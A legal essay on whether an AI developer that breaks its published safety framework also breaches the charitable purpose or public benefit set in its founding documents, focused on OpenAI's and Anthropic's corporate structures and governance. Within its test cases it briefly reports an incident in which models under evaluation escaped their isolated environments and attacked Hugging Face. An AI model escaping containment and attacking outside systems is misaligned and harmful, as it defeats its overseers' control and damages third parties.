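# Whether Breaching a Published AI Safety Framework Breaches a Charitable Purpose or Public Benefit

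## The legal documents behind an AI developer's mission

Two leading AI developers have put a public purpose in their founding documents. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a for-profit company controlled by a charity whose purpose is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh humanity's long-term benefit alongside stockholders' financial interests. Both also publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test their models for and the safeguards they will apply if they find them.

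A developer can break its safety framework, for example by releasing a model before completing the tests it promised, or rewrite the framework so that the tests no longer prevent release. Whether either act breaches the developer's legal purpose depends first on what kind of legal entity the developer is and which of its documents contains the promise.

### Three legal forms

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charitable nonprofit, which has no owners. Its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a corporation and states its purpose, made it a "non-stock corporation" in Delaware. Non-stock means that nobody holds shares, so nobody has an owner's claim on the profits. The directors still owe the fiduciary duties of care and loyalty that come with running any corporation. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed when it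 restructured, the nonprofit's directors owe these duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. Those beneficiaries are too many and too scattered to go to court, so the state attorney general acts for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity".

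A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company that can pay dividends and list on a stock exchange. Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit that the founders named in the certificate. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on how this could have mattered when Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter in 2022. The offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public square. The directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern against the price.

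The PBC form does much less to help the public enforce any of this. In its 2023 account of its own governance, Anthropic pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that becoming a PBC does not make directors directly accountable to anyone else. The same account says Delaware law permits the balancing of interests, whereas Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, says the company is required to balance them. The later wording is closer to the statute, but even a duty to balance falls short of what a charity's directors owe. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and advocates, made this objection to OpenAI's restructuring while it was still a proposal. The coalition argued that a PBC's directors have no primary duty to put the charitable mission above everything else unless a special clause in the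 certificate gives them one.

The third form is the purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves an aim instead of named people, so someone else must have the right to enforce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. According to its outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic, which the trustees are supposed to watch over, and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The company and these stockholders can enforce the trustees' duty to use their powers so that Anthropic combines profit with its public benefit and with the interests of those it affects.

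### Which document outranks which

An AI developer makes promises in many places, and the law gives them very different weight. A corporation's governing documents have a fairly strict order of authority. A bylaw that conflicts with the certificate of incorporation is void, and a board resolution cannot override a bylaw. The higher documents are also harder to change.

| Rank | Document | Who can change it | Examples |
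|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certificate of incorporation | In a company with stock, directors and stockholders together, through a filing with the state | OpenAI's and Anthropic's stated purposes |
| 2 | Bylaws | Stockholders, and the board if the certificate allows it | Rules on meetings, officers and committees |
| 3 | Board resolutions | The board alone | The 2024 resolution on the powers of OpenAI's safety committee |
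| 4 | Contracts and agreements with regulators | The parties, by agreement | OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California |
| 5 | Published policies | The developer, usually at will | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 6 | Public statements | Whoever speaks for the company | Slogans, blog posts, mission lines in tax forms |

A contract ranks fourth, below a board resolution, but it can be harder to get out of. It cannot authorize what the certificate forbids. However, a board can reverse its own resolution, while it needs the other party's consent to end a contract. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General ends only if both parties agree in writing, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

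The bottom row causes the most confusion because it is the one the public sees. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement in OpenAI's nine annual tax filings, the last of which removed every reference to safety. These changes are evidence of what the leadership was thinking, but they did not amend the certificate, which contains the legally binding mission. Flattering statements are not binding either. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 listing, but Ortutay notes that it bound nobody. A company's shorthand for its mission can also mislead. Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do), when the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it.

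### OpenAI: a charity in control of a company

OpenAI adopted its current structure in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and declined to object. The original nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., is now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI Group PBC, which sits below it, builds and sells the models. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the charitable purpose in the nonprofit's articles as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The Delaware Department of Justice describes the same mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation, and according to Not For Private Gain, the company's certificate explicitly makes that mission its public benefit.

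According to Fortune, the Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft owns 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, the Class N stock, and does not depend on how much of the company it owns, so Fortune conflates ownership with control when it describes the nonprofit as ceding 74% of its control. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the holder of the Class N stock has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and can also remove them. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell the company or its material assets, or to create other shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

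OpenAI Group's certificate contains a mission-only rule, under which directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the stockholders' financial interests. This is the sort of special clause the critics had said a PBC would need, though it covers only one class of decision. The Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when the model is within the applicable risk thresholds. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that it had twice formally asked for a delay.

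The two boards have nearly the same members, which is the weak point of this structure. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The deadline for naming a second director who would serve only the Foundation was late October. A director on both boards owes undivided loyalty to the mission when acting for the Foundation but, except on safety questions, must balance three sets of interests when acting for OpenAI Group. The California Attorney General got OpenAI to agree to annual training on these differing duties.

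OpenAI's history also gives some reason for caution about how much power legal control confers in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its undoubted power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving.

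### Anthropic: a company with a trust beside it

Anthropic has no charitable parent. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation and has been publicly traded since November 19, 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous author loops, quotes the specific public benefit from the company's certificate as it stood shortly before the listing, which was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The prospectus changes the wording to "responsible development and maintenance" but keeps the same substance.

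Control is split between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven co-founders, and each side holds it through a single share with no claim on profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out how the classes work:

- **Class T** is the trust's share. It elects what the prospectus calls a majority of the board, and it has no expiry date.
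- **Class F** belongs to a company that the co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else that stockholders decide, including the election of every director the trust does not pick. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's. It disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days.
- **Class A** is the stock the public can buy. All the Class A shares together never carry more than 49.9% of the vote.

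Amazon, Google and others hold a fourth class of shares, which has almost no votes and which Anthropic confusingly also calls Class N. Employees get a fifth, Class E, with a vote on a few matters.

The trust's majority on the board depends on a seat it cannot fill alone. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors on its own and that the other stockholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Before the listing, on the reading by loops, the trust elected four of the seven outright. So if the trustees believed that the board had betrayed the company's purpose, they could now replace three directors by themselves but would need the founders' side to cooperate to replace a fourth. Gadinis,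 the Berkeley professor, makes a similar point to Ortutay, and adds that the trust has no say in the everyday decisions of directors or managers.

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in late October 2026. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and its newer members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. They can also lose their powers involuntarily. Morley and colleagues describe a failsafe that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to loops, neither the trust agreement nor a related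 voting agreement was public in early October, and either could limit how the trustees use their vote.

### What a safety framework is

A developer's safety framework sets out when a model is too dangerous to release, which none of the structures above does. It typically names a few kinds of dangerous capability, sets thresholds for each, explains how the developer will test for them, and lists the safeguards required before a model that crosses a threshold is developed further or released. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a typical example. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI commits to stop further development once a model reaches a "critical" level in biological and chemical research, cyber operations or AI research. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, outside parties help with the testing,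 and the rules cover models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The developer writes its safety framework itself and can adopt or change it without a stockholder vote or an amendment to its certificate. The framework and the certificate can therefore easily become inconsistent. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the text did not reflect the split into Foundation and PBC or the safety committee's agreed power to halt a release. In May 2026 the company also published a second, narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy Californian and European rules.

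Developers with an ordinary corporate form, such as Google and Meta, also publish frameworks. Neither company has a charitable purpose or a specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, so breaking its framework would not breach one. Regulators, customers or investors who relied on the framework might have other grounds for complaint.

### The argument in five steps

For OpenAI and Anthropic, breaching the framework breaches the mission only if five things are all true.

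1. **The mission is legally binding.** Both companies have a purpose in their certificates, at the top of the ranking. What differs is the strength of the duty: the Foundation's directors must further the mission, while a PBC's directors must ordinarily balance it against other interests.
2. **The framework is part of the mission, or gives it content.** A framework is four ranks below the certificate, and the developer can usually change it at will. Something has to connect the two, whether a board decision, an agreement with a regulator, or the argument that "responsibly" and "benefits all of humanity" mean little until somebody says what precautions they call for.
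3. **The developer breached the framework.** This is harder to establish than it sounds when the text contains words such as "sufficient", or when the developer amended the text the week before.
4. **The breach lay outside the directors' protected discretion.** Courts do not normally second-guess directors who were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith, even when the decision turns out badly.
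5. **Someone entitled to sue can prove it.** For the OpenAI Foundation that chiefly means an attorney general, and for a PBC it means stockholders. Either would need test results, internal messages and board minutes, most of which are in the developer's own hands.

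## What a purpose such as "benefit all of humanity" requires

A binding mission is only worth enforcing if it rules something out. OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a competent lawyer could defend almost any decision as serving that purpose. For example, the lawyer could argue that releasing a model early spreads its benefits sooner, or that releasing it late gives people time to prepare. The wording does forbid some conduct, though probably less than OpenAI's critics would like. Anthropic's promise to develop AI "responsibly" works differently.

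### How courts read the words

Delaware courts read a certificate of incorporation much as they read a contract. They start with the ordinary meaning of the words in the context of the whole document, and they stop there if only one reading is reasonable. If the words can reasonably have two meanings, they look at evidence outside the document, such as earlier versions, what the drafters said at the time and how the organization behaved afterwards.

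Not For Private Gain argued in its April 2025 open letter that building AGI is not itself OpenAI's mission. It relied first on the plain text. In case a court found the text ambiguous, it added evidence such as a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". The text alone is probably enough on this point.

It is less clear how far "benefits" includes safety. A technology that kills a great many people does not benefit humanity, so the ordinary meaning of the word rules out extreme danger. But that meaning does not settle how much caution directors should take when they are unsure whether a model is dangerous.

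Statements by OpenAI and its founders help show what the purpose requires. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the undisputed facts of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026). They include the founders' agreement in 2015 that "safety should be a first-class requirement", and a March 2019 announcement in which OpenAI described its mission as "ensuring the creation and adoption of safe and beneficial AGI". In 2023 Sam Altman told Congress that the directors had to further a mission of "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial". In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) traced its founding to a recognition that AGI would bring benefits and also "risks that must be quickly realized and safely addressed".

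OpenAI put the present wording into its certificate in April 2020, about a year after that announcement, so a defendant could argue that its drafters knew they could include the word "safe" and left it out. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that anyone thought unsafe AGI would count as a benefit. The evidence is enough to bring safety within the mission, but not any particular test or threshold.

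### When a purpose is too vague

The classic authority on vague purposes is *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*, an English case about a will. In 1801 Ann Cracherode left the rest of her personal estate to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he most approved of. According to the law report on vLex, her next of kin asked the court to declare the gift void, and the bishop disclaimed any personal interest in the money. Sir William Grant ruled for the relatives in 1804. According to a summary of the case, he held that "benevolence and liberality" did not confine the bishop to charity.

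Lord Eldon upheld the ruling in 1805. Many kind and generous acts are not charitable in law, so the bishop could have spent the money on almost anything decent, and a judge would have had no standard for reviewing his choices. Eldon said that a court "can neither reform maladministration, nor direct a due administration" of such a trust.

English judges have applied the rule strictly. In *Chichester Diocesan Fund & Board of Finance (Incorporated) v Simpson* (1944), the House of Lords struck down a man's gift of his very large residuary estate for "charitable or benevolent" objects, because the word "or" let his executors choose objects that were benevolent but not charitable.

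"Benefit all of humanity" would survive this test, though it sounds at least as loose as "benevolence and liberality". A wholly charitable purpose does not fail for being general, because the Crown or the court can settle the details. OpenAI's founders confined the nonprofit to "charitable and/or educational purposes" as federal tax law defines them, a limit that Cracherode's will lacked.

American law also permits broad purposes. In the Musk case, OpenAI (2025) argued in its motion for summary judgment that Musk's donations were for its general purposes and so created no charitable trust he could enforce. Gonzalez Rogers sent the dispute over the terms of the donations to trial. In the order on FindLaw, she noted that the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, allows broad charitable purposes. A gift to a hospital "to support medical research" is specific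 enough, even though research is much of what a research hospital does.

The trial did not settle what OpenAI's purpose requires. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, and did not decide whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission (Murray and Andhov, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, 2026).

*Morice* poses even less risk to Anthropic because its rule concerns trusts. A Delaware business corporation can exist for any lawful purpose, and a PBC must also have a specific public benefit that fits the statute's definition.

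It is easier to show that a purpose is valid than that a director has breached it. A court decides validity by asking whether the purpose is charitable, but to find a breach it has to say that a particular decision falls outside the purpose. Trustees of a charity for the relief of sickness breach its purpose if they buy themselves a yacht, but not if they fund a malaria clinic over a cancer ward, even if the ward would have saved more lives. The broader the purpose, the more decisions resemble the choice between the clinic and the ward. Eldon's worry that courts would be unable to correct bad administration then applies to each of those decisions.

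### How the wording changed

Both companies have changed the wording of their certificates. OpenAI's 2015 certificate is attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's attorney general, and OpenAI quoted the 2020 version in its motion against Musk. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's certificate from copies that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the State of Delaware.

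| Certificate | What the company undertakes | For whose good |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2015 | "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" | "the public" |
| OpenAI, April 2020 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits" | "all of humanity" |
| Anthropic, 2021 | "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" | "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" |
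| Anthropic, later versions up to 2024 | The same | "the long term benefit of humanity" |

OpenAI's original purpose was an activity, funding research. In a further sentence, OpenAI promised that the resulting technology would benefit the public. The 2020 amendment made that outcome the purpose and replaced a promise to "seek to open source technology" with a promise to seek to distribute it, both only "when applicable".

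The amendment also narrowed the subject from AI in general to AGI. OpenAI could therefore argue that the purpose doesn't cover a model that falls short of AGI. That argument isn't strong, because the 2020 certificate still contains the statement that the "resulting technology will benefit the public", which most naturally includes whatever OpenAI builds on the way to AGI. The argument also gets harder to make with each generation of models.

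Neither version of OpenAI's purpose, as quoted in these documents, contains the word "safe". The 2015 certificate dedicated OpenAI's property to the purposes in Article Three, which does not mention safety. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, incorrectly states that the certificate irrevocably dedicated the property to advancing safe AI research.

OpenAI's tax filings used to mention safety in its mission. Charities describe their mission each year on a form for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, extracted OpenAI's answers for 2016 to 2024. In 2016 OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". By 2021 it aimed to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself. The 2022 form added that its AI would be the kind that "safely benefits humanity", and the 2023 form kept this. In the 2024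 form OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

Fortune reported that the word "safely" had been in every earlier filing. In Willison's transcription, it appears only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, although "safe" had been there since 2016. The one sentence in the 2024 form was copied from OpenAI's certificate, where it had been the stated purpose since April 2020. For several years, then, the tax forms had described a more cautious mission than the one that legally bound the nonprofit.

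None of these edits changed the certificate. The form asks only for a brief description of the organization's "mission or most significant activities", which the charity can rewrite every year. OpenAI's early bylaws gave its members, who were its directors, a vote on any amendment to the certificate. The description still matters somewhat. Willison notes that the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is sticking to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. A plaintiff could also use the older forms to show that OpenAI's leaders once understood benefiting humanity to involve deploying AI responsibly.

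People also mistake other forms for the certificate. On a 2017 California form, OpenAI described its "primary activity" as advancing digital intelligence "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, later quoted this to the state's attorney general as OpenAI's "express purpose". The certificate attached to the form has a related but different clause, that the nonprofit "is not organized for the private gain of any person".

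Anthropic's one change was smaller. It dropped the list of cultural, social and technological improvements and added "long term". Directors can now cite those words to justify giving up a benefit today to avoid a later danger, but also to justify taking a risk today that they think will eventually benefit humanity.

### Results and manners of acting

OpenAI's purpose is to "ensure" a result, so it succeeds if AGI benefits humanity and fails if it doesn't. Anthropic's purpose includes acting "responsibly", which it can fail to do even if no harm results.

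To judge OpenAI by results, a court would have to wait until the effects of AGI were known and then separate OpenAI's contribution from everybody else's. Because no board can guarantee that AGI will benefit all of humanity, a court would almost certainly read "ensure" as a duty to pursue that result in good faith. Whether Anthropic behaved responsibly is easier to judge, because a court can look at what the company knew and did at the time. A safety framework is very useful here because it lists which tests to run, who reviews them, and which safeguards must be in place first. A developer that has published its own account of what careful development involves can't easily claim that nobody knows what "responsibly" means.

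The contrast isn't absolute, because OpenAI's wording also requires some precautions. A company that never checks its models can't be said to ensure anything about them, just as someone who crosses a motorway blindfolded and arrives unhurt has not *ensured* their own safety. And "responsibly" does not incorporate Anthropic's framework word for word. A company might depart from its framework because it has found a better test.

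Because of their legal forms, Anthropic's directors have a weaker duty than the OpenAI Foundation's directors, but the wording of Anthropic's purpose is much easier to apply to a single decision.

### Three test cases

Suppose a developer's own tests show that a model would give a novice real help in making a pandemic virus, and the directors release it without safeguards for the revenue. This is about as clear a breach as OpenAI's wording allows. "All of humanity" plausibly means that humanity gains overall and that the benefits don't go only to a favored few. It can't mean that every person must gain, since every useful technology leaves someone worse off. The directors could therefore point to the model's good uses, but these would have to be extraordinary to outweigh the risk of a pandemic, and they wouldn't explain the missing safeguards. This defense would be much stronger if the danger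 were a rise in online fraud. Under Anthropic's wording, the plaintiff needn't show that the risk outweighs the good uses, because releasing the model without safeguards is irresponsible even if nobody ever misuses it.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The coalition considers the attack foreseeable and avoidable, but concluded only that it "raises questions" about whether OpenAI was following the mission-only rule. If OpenAI's most persistent critics won't call this a breach of the mission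 on the public facts, a court is unlikely to find one without much more evidence.

Suppose a developer skips a test that its framework promised and releases the model, which proves harmless. Judged by results, OpenAI would have done nothing wrong, because humanity got a useful model and no harm. The plaintiff's best argument is that the directors were lucky and did not ensure the good result. That argument works if the company skipped its only serious check for a grave danger, but fails if five other tests had already shown that the model was too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic would find the omission harder to justify, because a skipped precaution bears directly on whether it acted responsibly. But it could also answer that the other five tests were precaution enough.

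Finally, a developer might withhold a model that would have saved lives, perhaps by speeding up the search for a cancer drug. Even if people died as a result, withholding it would breach OpenAI's or Anthropic's purpose only in strange circumstances, for example if directors kept a cure off the market to protect another investment. OpenAI's purpose does not require it to release any particular model, and the 2020 certificate commits it only to "seek to" distribute its technology, "when applicable". In the OpenAI Charter, a separate statement of principles, OpenAI even anticipates that it might stop competing and help another developer. Anthropic's purpose is more permissive still, because it covers developing and maintaining AI but does not mention distribution, and the words "long term" give directors a reason to accept a loss now.

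Both wordings therefore give directors more freedom to be cautious than to be reckless, although neither specifies exactly where caution should stop.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

The best case for enforcement depends on the reasons that directors may act on, not on a definition of what benefits humanity. A broad purpose allows directors to make many decisions, but only to further that purpose. If the minutes show that the Foundation's directors approved a dangerous release to support OpenAI Group's share price, a court can find a breach without calculating the effect on humanity, because private gain is not the purpose under any reading. The mission-only rule applies the same limit to OpenAI Group's directors on safety and security questions.

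Delaware authority supports intervening in serious cases. Not For Private Gain's open letter relies on the rule that an action violates a charity's certificate if it "poses a palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals. Of the three examples, that standard would cover the pandemic one and probably little else. The attorneys general also act as if the wording matters. Under its memorandum with the California Attorney General, the Foundation must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any change in OpenAI Group's mission, a requirement that would have little point if the existing wording bound nobody.

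Latsonas doubts that a duty to "humanity" can "constrain, discipline, or bind at all". He starts from *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case about two men who ran a property venture together. When their lease was about to end, the landlord offered Salmon a more valuable deal, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court found that Salmon had breached his fiduciary duty, which it described as demanding the strictest honor. The comparison is a good one because Salmon owed his duty to one man and had obviously gained at that man's expense, whereas almost every AI release helps some people and harms others, so a director can nearly always name somebody who benefited.

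He is criticizing the line in OpenAI's Charter about a fiduciary duty to humanity, but his objection also applies to the certificate. It shows that the purpose can't settle close calls, such as whether a model needed two more weeks of testing. It goes too far if it is taken to mean that the purpose settles nothing, because it doesn't apply to a director who released the model for the share price.

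Before the restructuring, a piece in Tech Policy Press proposed that OpenAI define in its PBC's certificate what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. OpenAI does not seem to have done so. According to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the new certificate does not incorporate even the Charter's commitment to stop competing and assist a safer project. As of September 2026, OpenAI had also not publicly explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security" decisions. Readers have to look to lower-ranking documents to learn which precautions the mission calls for.

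## Whether a board's safety policy becomes part of the purpose

The safety framework is the most detailed of these lower-ranking documents. A developer can usually repeal its framework without anyone else's permission, so the legal starting point is that the framework is a means of pursuing the purpose, not part of it.

Suppose a charity runs a hospital for the relief of the sick, and its infection-control policy tells staff to clean an operating theatre for 30 minutes between patients. A surgeon who starts after 20 minutes has broken the policy, and the hospital may discipline her, but the charity is still relieving the sick. If the board scrapped infection control to fit in more paying patients, an attorney general would have a good case based on the danger to patients and the board's reasons for accepting it. The old policy would mainly help to prove that the board knew of the danger.

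The 2025 open letter Not For Private Gain argued that removing the nonprofit's control of OpenAI would be "contrary to the Certificate" and therefore ultra vires (beyond the corporation's legal powers). That argument does not apply to an act that conflicts only with a policy.

This default is sensible because directors have to judge what the mission needs now, and policies go out of date. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If the framework's thresholds had been part of the charitable purpose, directors would have had to amend the certificate to change any threshold they thought was set at the wrong level.

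### How courts treat broken policies

Courts have mostly refused to treat a broken policy as a breach of duty in itself. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), Disney stockholders sued the board for approving a contract that gave Michael Ovitz about $140 million in severance after little more than a year as president. The Delaware Supreme Court said that ideals of good corporate governance are highly desirable but "do not define standards of liability".

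Those were general ideals rather than Disney's own rules, but a claim based on a company's own code can also fail. Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 2010 after an inquiry found that he had broken its code of conduct. Investors sued for securities fraud because the company had publicly promoted the code. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because it considered such a code "inherently aspirational", so publishing it did not imply that everyone obeyed it. A safety framework is more exposed to this kind of claim, because a promise to run a particular test before release is much more specific than a promise of integrity and easier to show to be false.

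The closest case to a broken safety framework is probably *UniSuper v. News Corporation* (2005), though it did not involve safety. Rupert Murdoch's company wanted its stockholders to approve a move from Australia to Delaware. To win over some large investors, it announced a board policy that any "poison pill", a defense against takeovers, would expire after a year unless stockholders voted to extend it. The stockholders approved the move. The board then adopted a pill and extended it without a stockholder vote.

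News Corporation argued that a board is free to drop its own policies. The Delaware judge accepted that this is normally true, but he let the investors' contract claim go ahead because they alleged that the board had promised the policy in exchange for their votes. The parties settled before trial. Without that exchange, the policy could not have bound the board, and even with it, the policy would have been a contractual obligation rather than part of the company's purpose.

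Delaware courts are less forgiving when directors pay no attention to safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The company pointed to its compliance with food regulations, but the court objected that the board itself had no system for monitoring food safety. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's directors couldn't defend themselves just by pointing to a published framework if they never checked whether anyone was following it.

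### Putting the framework in a binding document

The surest way to make a framework part of the purpose is to write it into the certificate. Delaware law allows a certificate's terms to depend on outside facts if the certificate clearly explains how those facts affect its terms. A purpose clause could therefore require a company to develop AI "in accordance with" a named safety framework.

Neither OpenAI's purpose clause nor Anthropic's names a safety framework. Drafters could name one in two ways. If the clause named the framework as it stood on a certain date, every later improvement would need a certificate amendment. If it named the framework "as amended from time to time", the board could rewrite the rules at any time, and the clause would only oblige the company to follow the current version. Even so, the second version would be useful because the company would have to change its rules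 openly before departing from them.

Bylaws are easier to change but can do less. In *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court said that bylaws should govern how a board decides, not dictate the substance of its business decisions. A bylaw requiring a committee to read the test results before each release would probably be valid, but one forbidding the release of any model above a certain threshold could be challenged because it could force directors to act against their own view of their duties.

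A contract can also make a framework legally binding. A government buyer, for example, could require a developer to follow its framework for as long as the contract lasts, and could sue if it didn't. But the developer would owe that promise to the buyer, so breaking it wouldn't necessarily breach the developer's purpose, just as a charity can break its lease without breaching its purpose.

### Measuring public benefit under section 366

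Section 366 of Delaware's corporation law gives PBCs another way to connect a framework to their purpose. At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. The statement must contain four things:

- the objectives that the board has set for promoting them;
- the standards that the board has adopted for measuring progress;
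- objective facts, based on those standards, about whether the company met the objectives;
- an assessment of its success.

A board could adopt its safety framework as one of its section 366 standards. The company would then have to report facts measured against the framework, and a statement that left out a serious breach might mislead stockholders. But section 366 requires the company only to report, not to meet the standard, and the board can choose a different standard next time. A framework published on a website becomes a section 366 standard only if the board adopts it for that purpose.

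The statute also lets a company's certificate or bylaws require more frequent statements, publication, or the use of a third-party standard. Without such a provision, the company does not have to make its statements public. Not For Private Gain noted that the attorneys general went further with OpenAI, requiring its PBC to report publicly at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. If OpenAI measured that progress against its Preparedness Framework, it would struggle to argue later that the framework was unrelated to the mission. As of early September 2026, OpenAI had not published its first report, which was due by late October.

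### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The report is one of about 20 concessions that OpenAI made in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its restructuring. California's concessions are in a memorandum that both sides signed, and Delaware's are in a Statement of No Objection from its attorney general, Kathy Jennings. The clauses most directly about safety are nearly the same in both documents. The paragraph numbers below come from the memorandum and from Not For Private Gain's comparison.

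| California | Delaware | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation |
| 4 | 3 | OpenAI Group publishes the OpenAI Charter, whose principles it will use to carry out the mission |
| 5 | 4 | The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public |
| 7 | 5 | The Foundation must approve certain changes, including changes to OpenAI Group's Corporate Governance Guidelines |
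| 8 | 6 | The mission-only rule applies to safety and security issues |
| 9 | 7 | The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and has a contractual approval right |
| 10 | 8 | The committee's chair does not sit on OpenAI Group's board but may attend its meetings |
| 11 | 9 | The committee may require safeguards or halt a release, even where risk thresholds permit it |
| 13 | 11 | OpenAI Group gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge |
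| 17 | 15 | OpenAI Group reports publicly on its progress toward the mission every year |
| 18 | 16 | OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
| 19 | 17 | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes |

In September 2025, after reports linking ChatGPT to several deaths, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI's board that the safe deployment of AI was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs*, 2025). The letter didn't change the law, but the directors can't claim they didn't know how the officials who enforce the charitable purpose understood it.

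#### The Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter has four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. The most concrete promise comes under long-term safety. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left too little time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

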